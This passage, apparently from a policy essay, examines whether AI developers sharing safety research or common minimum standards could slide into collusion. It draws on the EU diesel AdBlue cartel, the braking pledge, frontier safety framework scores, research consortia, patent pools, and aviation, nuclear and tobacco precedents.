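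The two explanations may also be connected. A company thinking of breaking an agreement on dates would have had to worry that its rivals would notice, since they were receiving its technical reports. The sharing could therefore have helped enforce the delay without reducing anyone's research. The veto over announcements would have helped even more. Sharing only scientific findings and test methods would have been much less useful for enforcing the delay, which is probably one reason the 1969 decree treated unpublished company policy as restricted information.

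Carmakers may not have needed a formal pool to avoid competing. Nader quotes a *New York Times* report of May 1999 in which some car executives described a "gentleman's agreement" among Detroit companies not to compete on environmental issues. They said it had lasted until a couple of years earlier, when Ford broke it by publicly doing more than federal rules required. The executives were unnamed. The companies had also been working with the government on a joint clean-car programme since 1993, so the report doesn't show what would have happened without any cooperation. If the executives were right, the understanding continued for almost thirty years after the 1955 agreement ended.

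## Shared minimum standards as floors and as ceilings

The understanding that the Detroit executives described did not require shared research. Each company only had to know how much pollution control the others would settle for, and the legal limit was an obvious level to expect. Common safety standards for AI could have the same effect. A minimum standard, or floor, becomes a ceiling when firms agree, or come to expect, that nobody will exceed it. Critics of pooling fear that every developer will end up at the same modest level of safety and stay there.

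### How a floor becomes a ceiling

The simplest way to turn a shared minimum standard into a ceiling is an explicit agreement. Firms promise each other to meet the standard but not exceed it, or not to exceed it before a certain date, as American carmakers allegedly did with crankcase ventilation. Antitrust authorities know how to deal with such agreements once they find them.

A floor can also become a ceiling without any promise to stop there, because firms often exceed a standard only because they fear being left behind. Suppose that exceeding a standard costs an AI developer 2. If it does so alone, it wins business worth 1 and ends up 1 worse off. If its rival exceeds the standard, the developer loses business worth 5 unless it does the same. A developer that is sure its rival will stop at the minimum will therefore stop there too. If it is unsure, exceeding the standard is worthwhile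 when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one in four.

On these invented figures, two developers that know little about each other's plans may both do more than the minimum, and one frank conversation can lead both to do only the minimum. They don't have to promise anything, and neither has a reason to cheat afterwards. This makes the arrangement more stable than a price cartel, whose members can always gain by secretly undercutting each other.

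Courts and regulators can also turn a floor into a ceiling by accepting the common standard as sufficient, because a company then gains no legal protection by doing more. American judges usually treat compliance with industry practice as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company lost its case after barges sank in a storm, although hardly any tug operators supplied the radios that would have picked up the forecast. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Doctors have traditionally had more protection, because courts in malpractice cases mainly asked whether they had followed the profession's usual practice.

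New AI laws in the EU and California rely heavily on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting certain criteria. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A company that promises more than its rivals therefore takes on more legal risk, and its lawyers may prefer that it promise less.

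### How a minimum can push the best firm higher

A compulsory minimum can also lead a firm that already exceeds it to raise its quality further. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models two firms that each choose a level of quality, pay a fixed cost that rises with it, and then compete on price. Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality, so the firms earn most when one sells a good product at a high price and the other sells a poor one at a low price. A minimum standard forces the poor product closer in quality to the good one, which intensifies price competition, and the better firm raises its own quality to restore some of the difference.

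In a simple version of this model, with evenly spread tastes and a cost that rises with the square of quality, the weaker firm chooses a quality of 19 if the better firm's is 100. A minimum standard of 32 leads the better firm to raise its quality to about 103, while its price falls by about a tenth and its profit by about 23%. Customers gain mostly from the improved cheap product and the lower prices.

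The model depends on customers who can see quality and will pay for it, so it fits protecting a bank's data much better than preventing terrorism. It also depends on the two firms choosing their quality separately. The leader loses money under a standard strict enough to matter, so it would never volunteer for one. When leading AI companies propose a common minimum, they may care about safety for its own sake or want to burden smaller rivals, but the minimum may also require very little of anyone.

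### The diesel case

European carmakers are the clearest example of firms treating a legal minimum as a ceiling. Diesel engines emit harmful nitrogen oxides. Carmakers can remove them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, but the car then needs a separate tank that needs refilling. In 2007 EU law introduced minimum standards for these emissions. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?*, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed the technology in regular meetings known as "circles of five".

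According to the European Commission's official summary of the case, published in Polish as *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the companies agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km between refills. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, so for most of them this meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres. Small tanks saved space and weight, and therefore fuel.

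But the size of the tank also limits how clean the car can be without annoying its owner. If a carmaker used 2 litres of fluid per 1,000 km to remove more of the pollution, a 10-litre tank would be empty after 5,000 km. The carmaker would have to build a larger tank or make its customers refill twice as often as a rival's.

The companies knew that using more AdBlue could clean the exhaust better than the law required in some real driving conditions. They signalled to each other that, in the words of competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, "none of them would aim at cleaning above the minimum standard" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021)). They also exchanged figures on the tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption of particular models. The conduct lasted until 1 October 2014, when the companies confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform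 tank.

On 8 July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), a reprint of the Commission's press release. All three companies admitted taking part. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for limiting technical development, without any price fixing or market sharing, and it reduced the fines by 20% because this kind of case was new.

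The Commission objected that the meetings had reduced the carmakers' uncertainty about each other's plans. Before the meetings, BMW had to plan for the possibility that Daimler would advertise a cleaner car. Afterwards, it had much less reason to worry about that. The case therefore involved both an agreement on tanks and the kind of reassurance that can keep firms at a minimum standard even if they promise nothing.

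It is much less clear how much dirtier the air became. The companies never introduced the uniform tanks, and the European Commission accepted that the tanks they actually used stayed much larger than those they had discussed. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW's spokesman, Rebstock, wrote that the talks had no influence on BMW's products and that most of its vehicles had two tanks. He said the talks were meant to get the oil industry to build a convenient refilling network. He also pointed out that the Commission had dropped its more serious charges, including those about software to restrict AdBlue dosing and delaying filters for petrol cars.

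BMW had an obvious interest in saying so, but the larger tanks are an agreed fact. They do not settle the matter, because a carmaker can fit a large tank and still use AdBlue sparingly so that the owner seldom has to refill it. The Commission did not need to settle it, because it classed the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that an authority can condemn it without measuring its effects. The case is good evidence that competitors will use technical meetings to reassure each other, but it does not show how much pollution the reassurance caused.

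The decision also matters for dangers that customers will not pay to prevent. People who never bought a diesel car still breathe diesel exhaust. In Autocar Pro's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*, Vestager says that "all citizens", not only the cars' users, must be able to trust that manufacturers compete to reduce emissions. An authority that took this view of AI could object to an agreement not to exceed a minimum for biological safeguards, even if no customer had asked for stronger ones.

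### What the carmakers were free to do together

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department wrote to the companies about eight other kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, *Case AT.40178* (European Commission, 2021), gives the department's view and is not a formal decision. It is still one of the most useful documents for anyone designing a safety pool, because it gives reasons for each of the eight.

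| What the carmakers did together | Main reasons for not pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each carmaker supplies its own dosing data for each model, and the platform does not appear to make cleaning less effective |
| Focused their joint work on liquid AdBlue systems | Each remains free to develop and sell other cleaning technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers can use any bottle or pump, and there is no apparent effect on cleaning |
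| Wrote common specification sheets for parts | The sheets set minimum quality requirements, and each company may demand more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can make one product that suits all such cars |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Buyers do not appear to choose a car by its warning system |
| Discussed a refilling network | Carmakers need one to sell the cars, and they share data on expected demand only in anonymous, combined form |
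| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | The companies may try to influence legislation this way but may not coordinate what they sell |

The specification sheets are the closest to a safety floor because the carmakers agreed on a minimum quality for parts, and any of them could still insist on better ones. The tank agreement differed because it fixed something that limited the whole car's performance, and because the companies told each other that they did not intend to do better.

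Similar distinctions are possible for AI. A common scale for rating jailbreaks resembles the filler neck, since it makes different companies' products easier to handle without determining how safe any of them is. Shared software for running safety tests resembles the dosing platform, provided each company chooses its own limits. An agreement on how much computing power to reserve for monitoring a new model would be closest to the tank. A company has to plan for that early, and if it reserves too little, it cannot easily monitor the model more closely later.

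The letter is less reassuring about research. The department accepted the decision to concentrate on liquid systems because each company remained free to pursue alternatives, but a company with that freedom may still have little reason to use it. If three AI developers jointly improve one method of training models to refuse dangerous requests, each can still try another method but may find the shared one good enough. The department was deciding whether the carmakers had broken the law, so it didn't need to ask whether they were still exploring enough different ideas. It also tolerated a common position on future laws, whereas the American smog decree barred most joint statements to regulators.

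### The pledge on automatic emergency braking

In the diesel case, the standard was a law that the carmakers undermined in private. In March 2016, a larger group of carmakers made a public pledge to meet a minimum, addressed to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. The twenty companies, which sold more than 99% of new cars in the United States, promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on almost all of them by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would achieve this three years sooner than a regulation could. The Institute expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in those three years.

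Consumer groups thought the standard was too low. A braking system qualified if it reduced the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both, so a car could pass and still hit the vehicle in front. Nobody could enforce the promise, and the Center for Auto Safety, Consumer Watchdog and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had petitioned for a binding rule two months earlier. NHTSA turned them down in 2017.

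By the end of 2023, the Institute reported that all twenty carmakers had met their pledged target for light vehicles. The common minimum acted as a floor on timing, since the deadline didn't stop companies from moving sooner. Toyota announced in the same month as the pledge that it was aiming for the end of 2017.

It is less clear how well the systems worked. So many vehicles passed the original tests that the Institute introduced harder ones, at speeds from 31 to 43 miles per hour. When it published results for ten small SUVs in April 2024, only the Subaru Forester earned the top rating. That month NHTSA issued a regulation requiring cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians, even in the dark. As issued, it gave carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

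This record supports both sides. The pledge quickly put a basic system in nearly every new car, including cheap ones whose buyers might never have paid extra for it. Critics can reply that a real standard came eight years later, perhaps partly because the pledge had made it seem less urgent. There is no sign that the carmakers agreed to do only the minimum. A simpler explanation is that a company whose brakes worked well at 40 miles per hour had no public score to prove it. When a test doesn't distinguish good products from excellent ones, companies can stay at the minimum without agreeing to do so.

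### How alike the AI safety frameworks are

AI developers do not yet have a common minimum of this kind, but most of the leading ones publish safety frameworks, and each can read what the others have promised. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if the framework left almost no room for improvement.

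The frameworks cover much the same subjects and have the same gaps. Nine of the twelve companies track two to four kinds of risk, mostly from among weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. None commits to a proper process for finding kinds of risk not yet listed, although an early version of OpenAI's framework did. None defines how much risk it will accept in terms an outsider could check. The median score for protection against loss of control is 6%, which fits the earlier finding that rivalry does little to improve protection against dangers buyers cannot observe.

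The companies' promises differ a good deal in strength, however. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best single company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
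| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Copying the best provisions would triple the median score and raise even Anthropic's by 20 points, so the frameworks have not all settled at a common ceiling. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk that no other company clearly matches. Nvidia promises regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. That may mean these leading companies could learn from the others, or that promises are easier to make for a company whose models are not very dangerous.

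The table also suggests that a common floor would be most useful in governance, where the gap between the median and the combined best is widest and companies could borrow most of what they lack from banks and airlines. In risk analysis, the best provisions combined score only 39%, probably because nobody has yet invented good enough methods. A minimum standard can spread existing methods, but companies still need a reason to look for better ones.

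These grades are for documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The ranking also depends on the grader. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but on the website AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' study, had also helped G42 write its framework.

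Companies could still drift slowly towards the bottom, even though they differ today. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both frameworks became vaguer. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous threshold, but removed the figure. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a general reference to an "appropriate governance function".

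The two revisions are what one would expect if developers were learning from each other how little they can promise without much criticism, though two are too few to show a trend, and the companies may have had good reasons that they didn't publish. The Frontier Model Forum has defended the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. A common floor would help with this problem, because a company could keep its safeguards without worrying that its rivals were dropping theirs.

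### The White House accord

The leading American developers may get their first common minimum standard from the accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the White House in September 2026. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards.

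The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

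*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The controls should monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, but the phrase doesn't rule out standards shared by all companies.

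If each company writes its own rules, weak rules are a greater danger than uniform ones. An auditor who checks a company against its own rules can only report whether it followed them, so a company that wants a clean report has a reason to write rules it is sure to meet. Common rules would at least let outsiders compare the six companies. But they would also bring the companies together to discuss how much monitoring is enough, and the trouble in the diesel case started with discussions of this kind.

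Suppose one company plans to check everything its AI agents do, and two others plan to check a tenth of it. A common minimum of one tenth lets the first company keep its plan. But if the other two tell it while drafting the standard that they will stop at a tenth, its finance department will probably ask why it is paying to check more. The companies can avoid this by discussing what the minimum should be without revealing what each intends to do above it.

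Government involvement offers limited protection. An official's presence does not make a side agreement lawful, even when the official is Andrew Ferguson, who has criticised the companies for wanting an antitrust exemption and attended the December meeting as a vice chair of the task force. The federal government had encouraged the carmakers' smog research before suing them over it. The accord could also carry more weight than its drafters intended. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into binding regulation. If it does, a judge might treat compliance as sufficient care, even though the companies had chosen standards they could implement within two months.

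### Sharing a floor and still differing

Supporters of common standards reply that companies can share a minimum and still compete above it, much as Felstead expects laboratories that cooperate on safety to keep offering different products. The evidence mostly supports their claim that this is possible. Toyota aimed to meet the braking deadline almost five years early. The German carmakers built different tanks even after agreeing in principle on small ones. AI developers have all written frameworks on the same few risks, and the best framework scores four times as high as the worst.

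Companies that share a minimum standard may not differ on the dangers that matter most. A company exceeds a minimum when it expects to gain by doing so, and an AI company is more likely to gain from protecting customers' data than from guarding against the use of AI to make weapons. Where the expected gain is small, companies may stay above the minimum mainly because they are unsure what the others plan to do. In that case, a careless exchange of plans could do more damage than the standard itself.

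Standard-setters can preserve some of that uncertainty. Developers could give their unpublished plans to an independent body that keeps them confidential, much as the carmakers could share expected demand for AdBlue only in combined form. Test results could be published after a model's release, with scores that keep rising as safeguards improve, so that a company can show it has done more than the minimum.

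The minimum also needs to rise as methods improve. A fixed review schedule would help, but the rule for raising the minimum affects how hard companies work to improve safety. If the standards body always adopts the best company's latest method, that company's advantage lasts only until the next review. It may then hold back its next idea, unless its rivals have to pay for a licence or need a long time to catch up. If the companies themselves vote on the increase, the weakest have an incentive to vote for a small one.

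## What happened in industries that pooled research or safety data

Antitrust cases give a biased picture of pooling because authorities rarely investigate arrangements that work well. The smog and diesel cases therefore cannot show how often joint research goes wrong. Economists have tried to find out by following large numbers of firms before and after they joined research ventures, but their studies measure spending, patents and market shares, and almost never safety. Rivals in aviation, nuclear power and tobacco pooled work on safety itself, so those industries offer more direct evidence, though nothing close to a controlled comparison.

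### Research consortia

In 1987 fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel and IBM, founded Sematech to improve how they made chips. The consortium spent about $200 million a year, nearly half of it from the Defense Department. Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million, and could spend whatever it liked on its own research.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared members with other American chip companies, using 689 annual observations of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for each firm's usual spending, its age and conditions in the industry, they estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, or about $300 million a year in total. Members' average spending still rose, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but other firms' average rose much faster, from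 7.4% to 11.3%.

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations of what Sematech did. If it committed members to research that benefits the whole industry, their research spending should have risen. If it kept them from repeating each other's work, their spending should have fallen with no loss of knowledge. The results fit the second explanation better, but they would also fit free riding, in which members spend less and learn less. Productivity figures might have distinguished reduced duplication from free riding, but they were too erratic to show any effect. Intel believed that its contribution of about $17 million a year had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing.

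The evidence is also limited. The 689 observations cover only six of the fourteen founders, with 32 annual observations of those six after the consortium began. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, calls the effect on spending small and only marginally significant.

Japanese consortia seem to have increased their members' research spending. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998) found that companies which often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Their second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), examined about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. It compared members' patents in each consortium's technology before, during and after they took part with those of similar companies outside. Simple comparisons showed large gains in patenting, but a stricter one, which allowed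 for lasting differences between companies and between consortia, put the gain at about 5%.

Consortia produced more when they did basic research and when their members already worked on similar technologies. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though this effect was too weak to hold in the strictest test. Budget size made little difference.

Consortium members' advantage over outsiders in patenting levelled off or shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew. Many consortia owned the patents from their joint research, so Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful discoveries until they could patent them alone. Members of a safety pool would have the same incentive to hold back discoveries.

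OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work on very similar technology, which, based on this evidence, should help them use each other's findings. But they are also direct rivals, and the Japanese organisers often avoided putting direct rivals together. The results are therefore most encouraging for joint work on basic questions, and less so for safeguards nearly ready to sell. Even for basic research, patents are a poor measure of safety, because a consortium can patent many inventions without making anyone safer.

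### Research ventures and collusion

Some firms may join research ventures for reasons that have little to do with research. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by confessing. This made price fixing riskier but did not change the technical benefits of joint research, so companies that wanted only the research had no obvious reason to react.

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) examined research joint ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. After the United States expanded leniency in 1993 for companies that report cartels they belong to, the probability that a company joined a venture fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in oil refining. The estimates vary widely with the definition of each market, from 20% to 94% in telecommunications.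 The declines are consistent with collusion but do not prove it, because companies with honest intentions may also have stayed away for fear that a partner would accuse them of wrongdoing.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used market shares to test for collusion in research ventures. If companies join a venture to cut their costs, they should sell more and gain market share from outsiders. If they collude, they sell less at higher prices and lose share. On average, market shares barely changed. Companies in ventures with firms from other markets gained share, while those in ventures with direct competitors lost it. The losses pointed to collusion once a company's network of ventures included about 18% of its direct competitors, a level that a pool of the leading AI developers would easily exceed.

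The same test could mislead an authority investigating a safety pool. Stricter safeguards can drive away a developer's customers, so the members might lose market share simply by becoming safer.

Neither study measured the quality of what the companies sold. Price collusion harms customers, but it doesn't necessarily make products more dangerous. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms that collude on output compete harder on quality. The two studies are better evidence that conversations that begin with research can move on to other subjects, which for AI developers could include release dates and each company's planned spending on safety.

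### Patent pools

In a patent pool, companies combine their patents and license them together. The first American pool covered sewing machines and lasted from 1856 to 1877. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2009) measured progress partly by the machines' speed in stitches per minute. Progress slowed for both members and outsiders as soon as the pool formed, and resumed only after it dissolved.

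In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2016) studied twenty industries that formed pools in the 1930s, when the New Deal had relaxed antitrust enforcement. They found that patenting in a technology fell by 14% for each additional patent that a pool contained. Their 2013 draft compared 433 narrowly defined technologies that the pools covered with 828 closely related ones, using 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends until a pool was formed. When they gave more weight to patents that later inventors often cited, the fall was 11%, so some of the missing inventions were probably minor.

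The fall was almost entirely in technologies where the pool had combined competing firms' patents. Kodak and Technicolor, for example, had each been looking for a cheaper way to shoot colour films, but this work slowed after they pooled their patents in 1934.

Lampe and Moser's study of patent pools is the strongest statistical evidence that pooling between rivals can reduce innovation, but free riding among members cannot explain most of the reduction, because about 97% of the patent applications came from companies outside the pools. Lampe and Moser suggest that outsiders gave up partly because they would have had to face all the members together in court, and partly because some members had divided up markets. A safety pool that let anyone use its methods would not threaten outsiders with lawsuits. It would be more like these patent pools if it kept its safeguards for members, or if the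 members agreed who would sell what.

### Airlines

Chris Lehane of OpenAI cited airlines as a precedent for cooperating on safety, and they are the most successful one. US airlines compete on fares and routes but rarely advertise that they are safer than a rival. They also tell each other about their mistakes. In 1997, they and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find hazards before they caused accidents.

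The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a system in which pilots, mechanics and other staff report errors, generally without punishment unless they were reckless. A shared programme combines these reports with data from operators that account for 99% of US commercial airline operations. A safety team then proposes remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified, and can watch an airline more closely if it has not.

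In one case, pilots reported that a system that warns of high ground was going off when there was no danger. Some had begun to take the alarm less seriously. Analysts used the combined data to work out what set off the false alarms, the team recommended changes, and reports of false alarms fell. A single airline might have seen too few false alarms to recognise the pattern.

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the safety team. Nearly every airline took part in the team, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with. Flying was also getting safer before 1997. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has found that the risk worldwide has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. If the American risk would have halved anyway, other causes cut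 the remaining risk by about two-thirds. Those causes included sharing and luck, since fatal crashes were already so rare that one or two could change the figures considerably.

Sharing data also achieves little if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the NTSB, the independent agency that investigates accidents, states that existing data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there. The FAA did not analyse the data well enough or act in time. The army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took only a limited part in the reporting systems. FedScoop quotes the investigators as writing that "limited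 access to and use of" such data had kept industry and government from recognising the danger.

The airline precedent fits AI imperfectly because airlines mostly share reports of what went wrong. The manufacturers that sell them aircraft do most of the inventing, and they still compete with each other. An airline that reports a confusing alarm gives up no competitive advantage, unlike an AI developer that shares a new safeguard. In this respect, OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Boeing as much as they resemble an airline. Boeing designed the 737 MAX under pressure from a rival Airbus model, and airlines' pooled records of past flights could not have exposed a flaw in the plane before it flew. Two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

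### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 is a strong argument for sharing accounts of accidents. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake when a valve stuck open in much the same way, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

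The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in late 1979. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the legal minimum, and the institute judges plants against a higher standard that it calls excellence. Every two years or so, it sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to inspect each site and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public does not see the grades, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

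The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. US law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, up to a limit that now exceeds $100 million per reactor. A company with excellent plants therefore has good reason to worry about the worst plants run by other companies.

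The institute could put pressure on a member. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and its top executives left in 1988.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. As with aviation, it is impossible to say how much of this the institute achieved, because the regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and owners had a commercial reason to improve, since plants that shut down less often sell more electricity. Both the institute and the regulator also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

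The nuclear case is the best evidence that a common standard can raise firms' safety well above the legal minimum. But most of the institute's early members were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they gave up very little by sharing what they knew. Many plants later passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate at those plants and improved on some measures. Companies therefore seem to have kept cooperating on safety while competing on price, though none of them was selling safety to its customers.

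### Tobacco

In December 1953, soon after scientists showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York. The following month they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would jointly fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The body they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the next four decades.

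The US government sued the companies in 1999 under a law against racketeering. In August 2006, after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. Two of her findings are directly relevant to pooling.

Kessler found that the companies had used their joint research to maintain that the link between smoking and disease was still an open question, long after their own scientists had accepted it. Much of the work the council funded was respectable science about the causes of disease, but it did not examine whether cigarettes were among them. Industry lawyers chose some of the other projects for their value in lawsuits and publicity.

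She also found that the companies had a "gentleman's agreement" not to test the biological effects of smoking in their own American laboratories. The agreement did not hold completely. In 1968 a senior scientist at Philip Morris wrote that some rivals appeared to be expanding such work anyway. But in 1970 R. J. Reynolds abruptly closed a laboratory where its scientists had been testing smoke on animals, and Philip Morris bought one in Cologne, where it could do sensitive research at a distance.

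The tobacco companies did not want their rivals to do the research either, so this was not free riding. Kessler applied racketeering law, so she did not decide whether the agreement broke antitrust law. Minnesota had made that claim, among others, in a 1994 lawsuit, but the companies settled in 1998 before the jury reached a verdict.

### Why the outcomes differed, and which conditions hold for AI

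| Condition | Airlines | Nuclear operators | Tobacco companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Yes | Not during the years of joint research | Mostly voluntary oversight in the United States, stronger rules in the EU |
| Payment for harm | By the airline and its insurers | By the operator, then by all operators | Almost none until the 1990s | Uncertain |
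| Whether one firm's failure hurts its rivals | Somewhat | Severely | Yes, since proof against one brand counted against all | Probably after a disaster, much less after an ordinary failure |
| Whether members gain from not knowing | Very little | Very little | A great deal | Depends on the danger |

The third row does not separate the good cases from the bad one. Tobacco companies' reputations also depended on one another, which is why they cooperated to keep the evidence in doubt. The cases differed in how easily other people could see the harm. Nobody can dispute that a plane has crashed, so airlines can protect their common reputation only by preventing crashes. Lung cancer appears decades after the first cigarette and also strikes some people who never smoked, so for many years tobacco companies could protect their reputation more easily by disputing the cause.

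If an AI agent deletes a company's records, everybody involved soon knows, and the developer wants to find out why. But if long conversations with chatbots slowly make some lonely teenagers more depressed, the effect would be hard to prove, every developer's product might share it, and the remedy might be to make the product less engaging. A joint research fund on that subject would deserve more suspicion than one on jailbreaks, especially if its members stopped studying the question themselves.

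Liability can encourage companies to take care, but it can also encourage them to stay ignorant of dangers. A company that has to pay for an accident regardless of what it knew will want to learn about the danger early. If a court is likely to punish it mainly for having known, its lawyers may prefer that it not test for the danger. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes how aviation deals with this problem. A system set up with NASA in 1976 offers people who report safety issues confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement. AI developers have no comparably broad protection, and an internal report that a model is dangerous could become the main evidence in a lawsuit.

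AI developers have so far not behaved much like the tobacco companies. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering results about their own models after the 2025 joint evaluation, and both continue to study the dangers in their own laboratories. Anthropic even let METR publish a review that called its risk report inadequate. But the tobacco companies had an interest in not knowing the dangers because their product was already hugely profitable and no research could make it safe. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its own tests suggested that it could not control its best-selling model.

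The largest gap is in the first row. Airlines adopt the safety team's remedies voluntarily, but they know that an inspector will ask about them and that the FAA can ground an airline that breaks the rules. The nuclear institute could warn a stubborn member that the regulator might close its plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. The White House accord poses no comparable threat to the six companies that signed it. If one ignores what a pool has learned, the others can complain or expel it, but they cannot make it stop selling its model.

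## Which forms of pooling pass, and how the gains are weighed

Airlines and nuclear operators probably made their industries safer by pooling, and they gave up little competition in doing so. AI developers may give up more. The fourth premise of the argument for harm is that a pool's gains don't outweigh the competition it removes. An economist can weigh all the gains against the losses, but a judge often can't, because competition law excludes some gains, including those that supporters of pooling care about most.

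### What an American court will weigh

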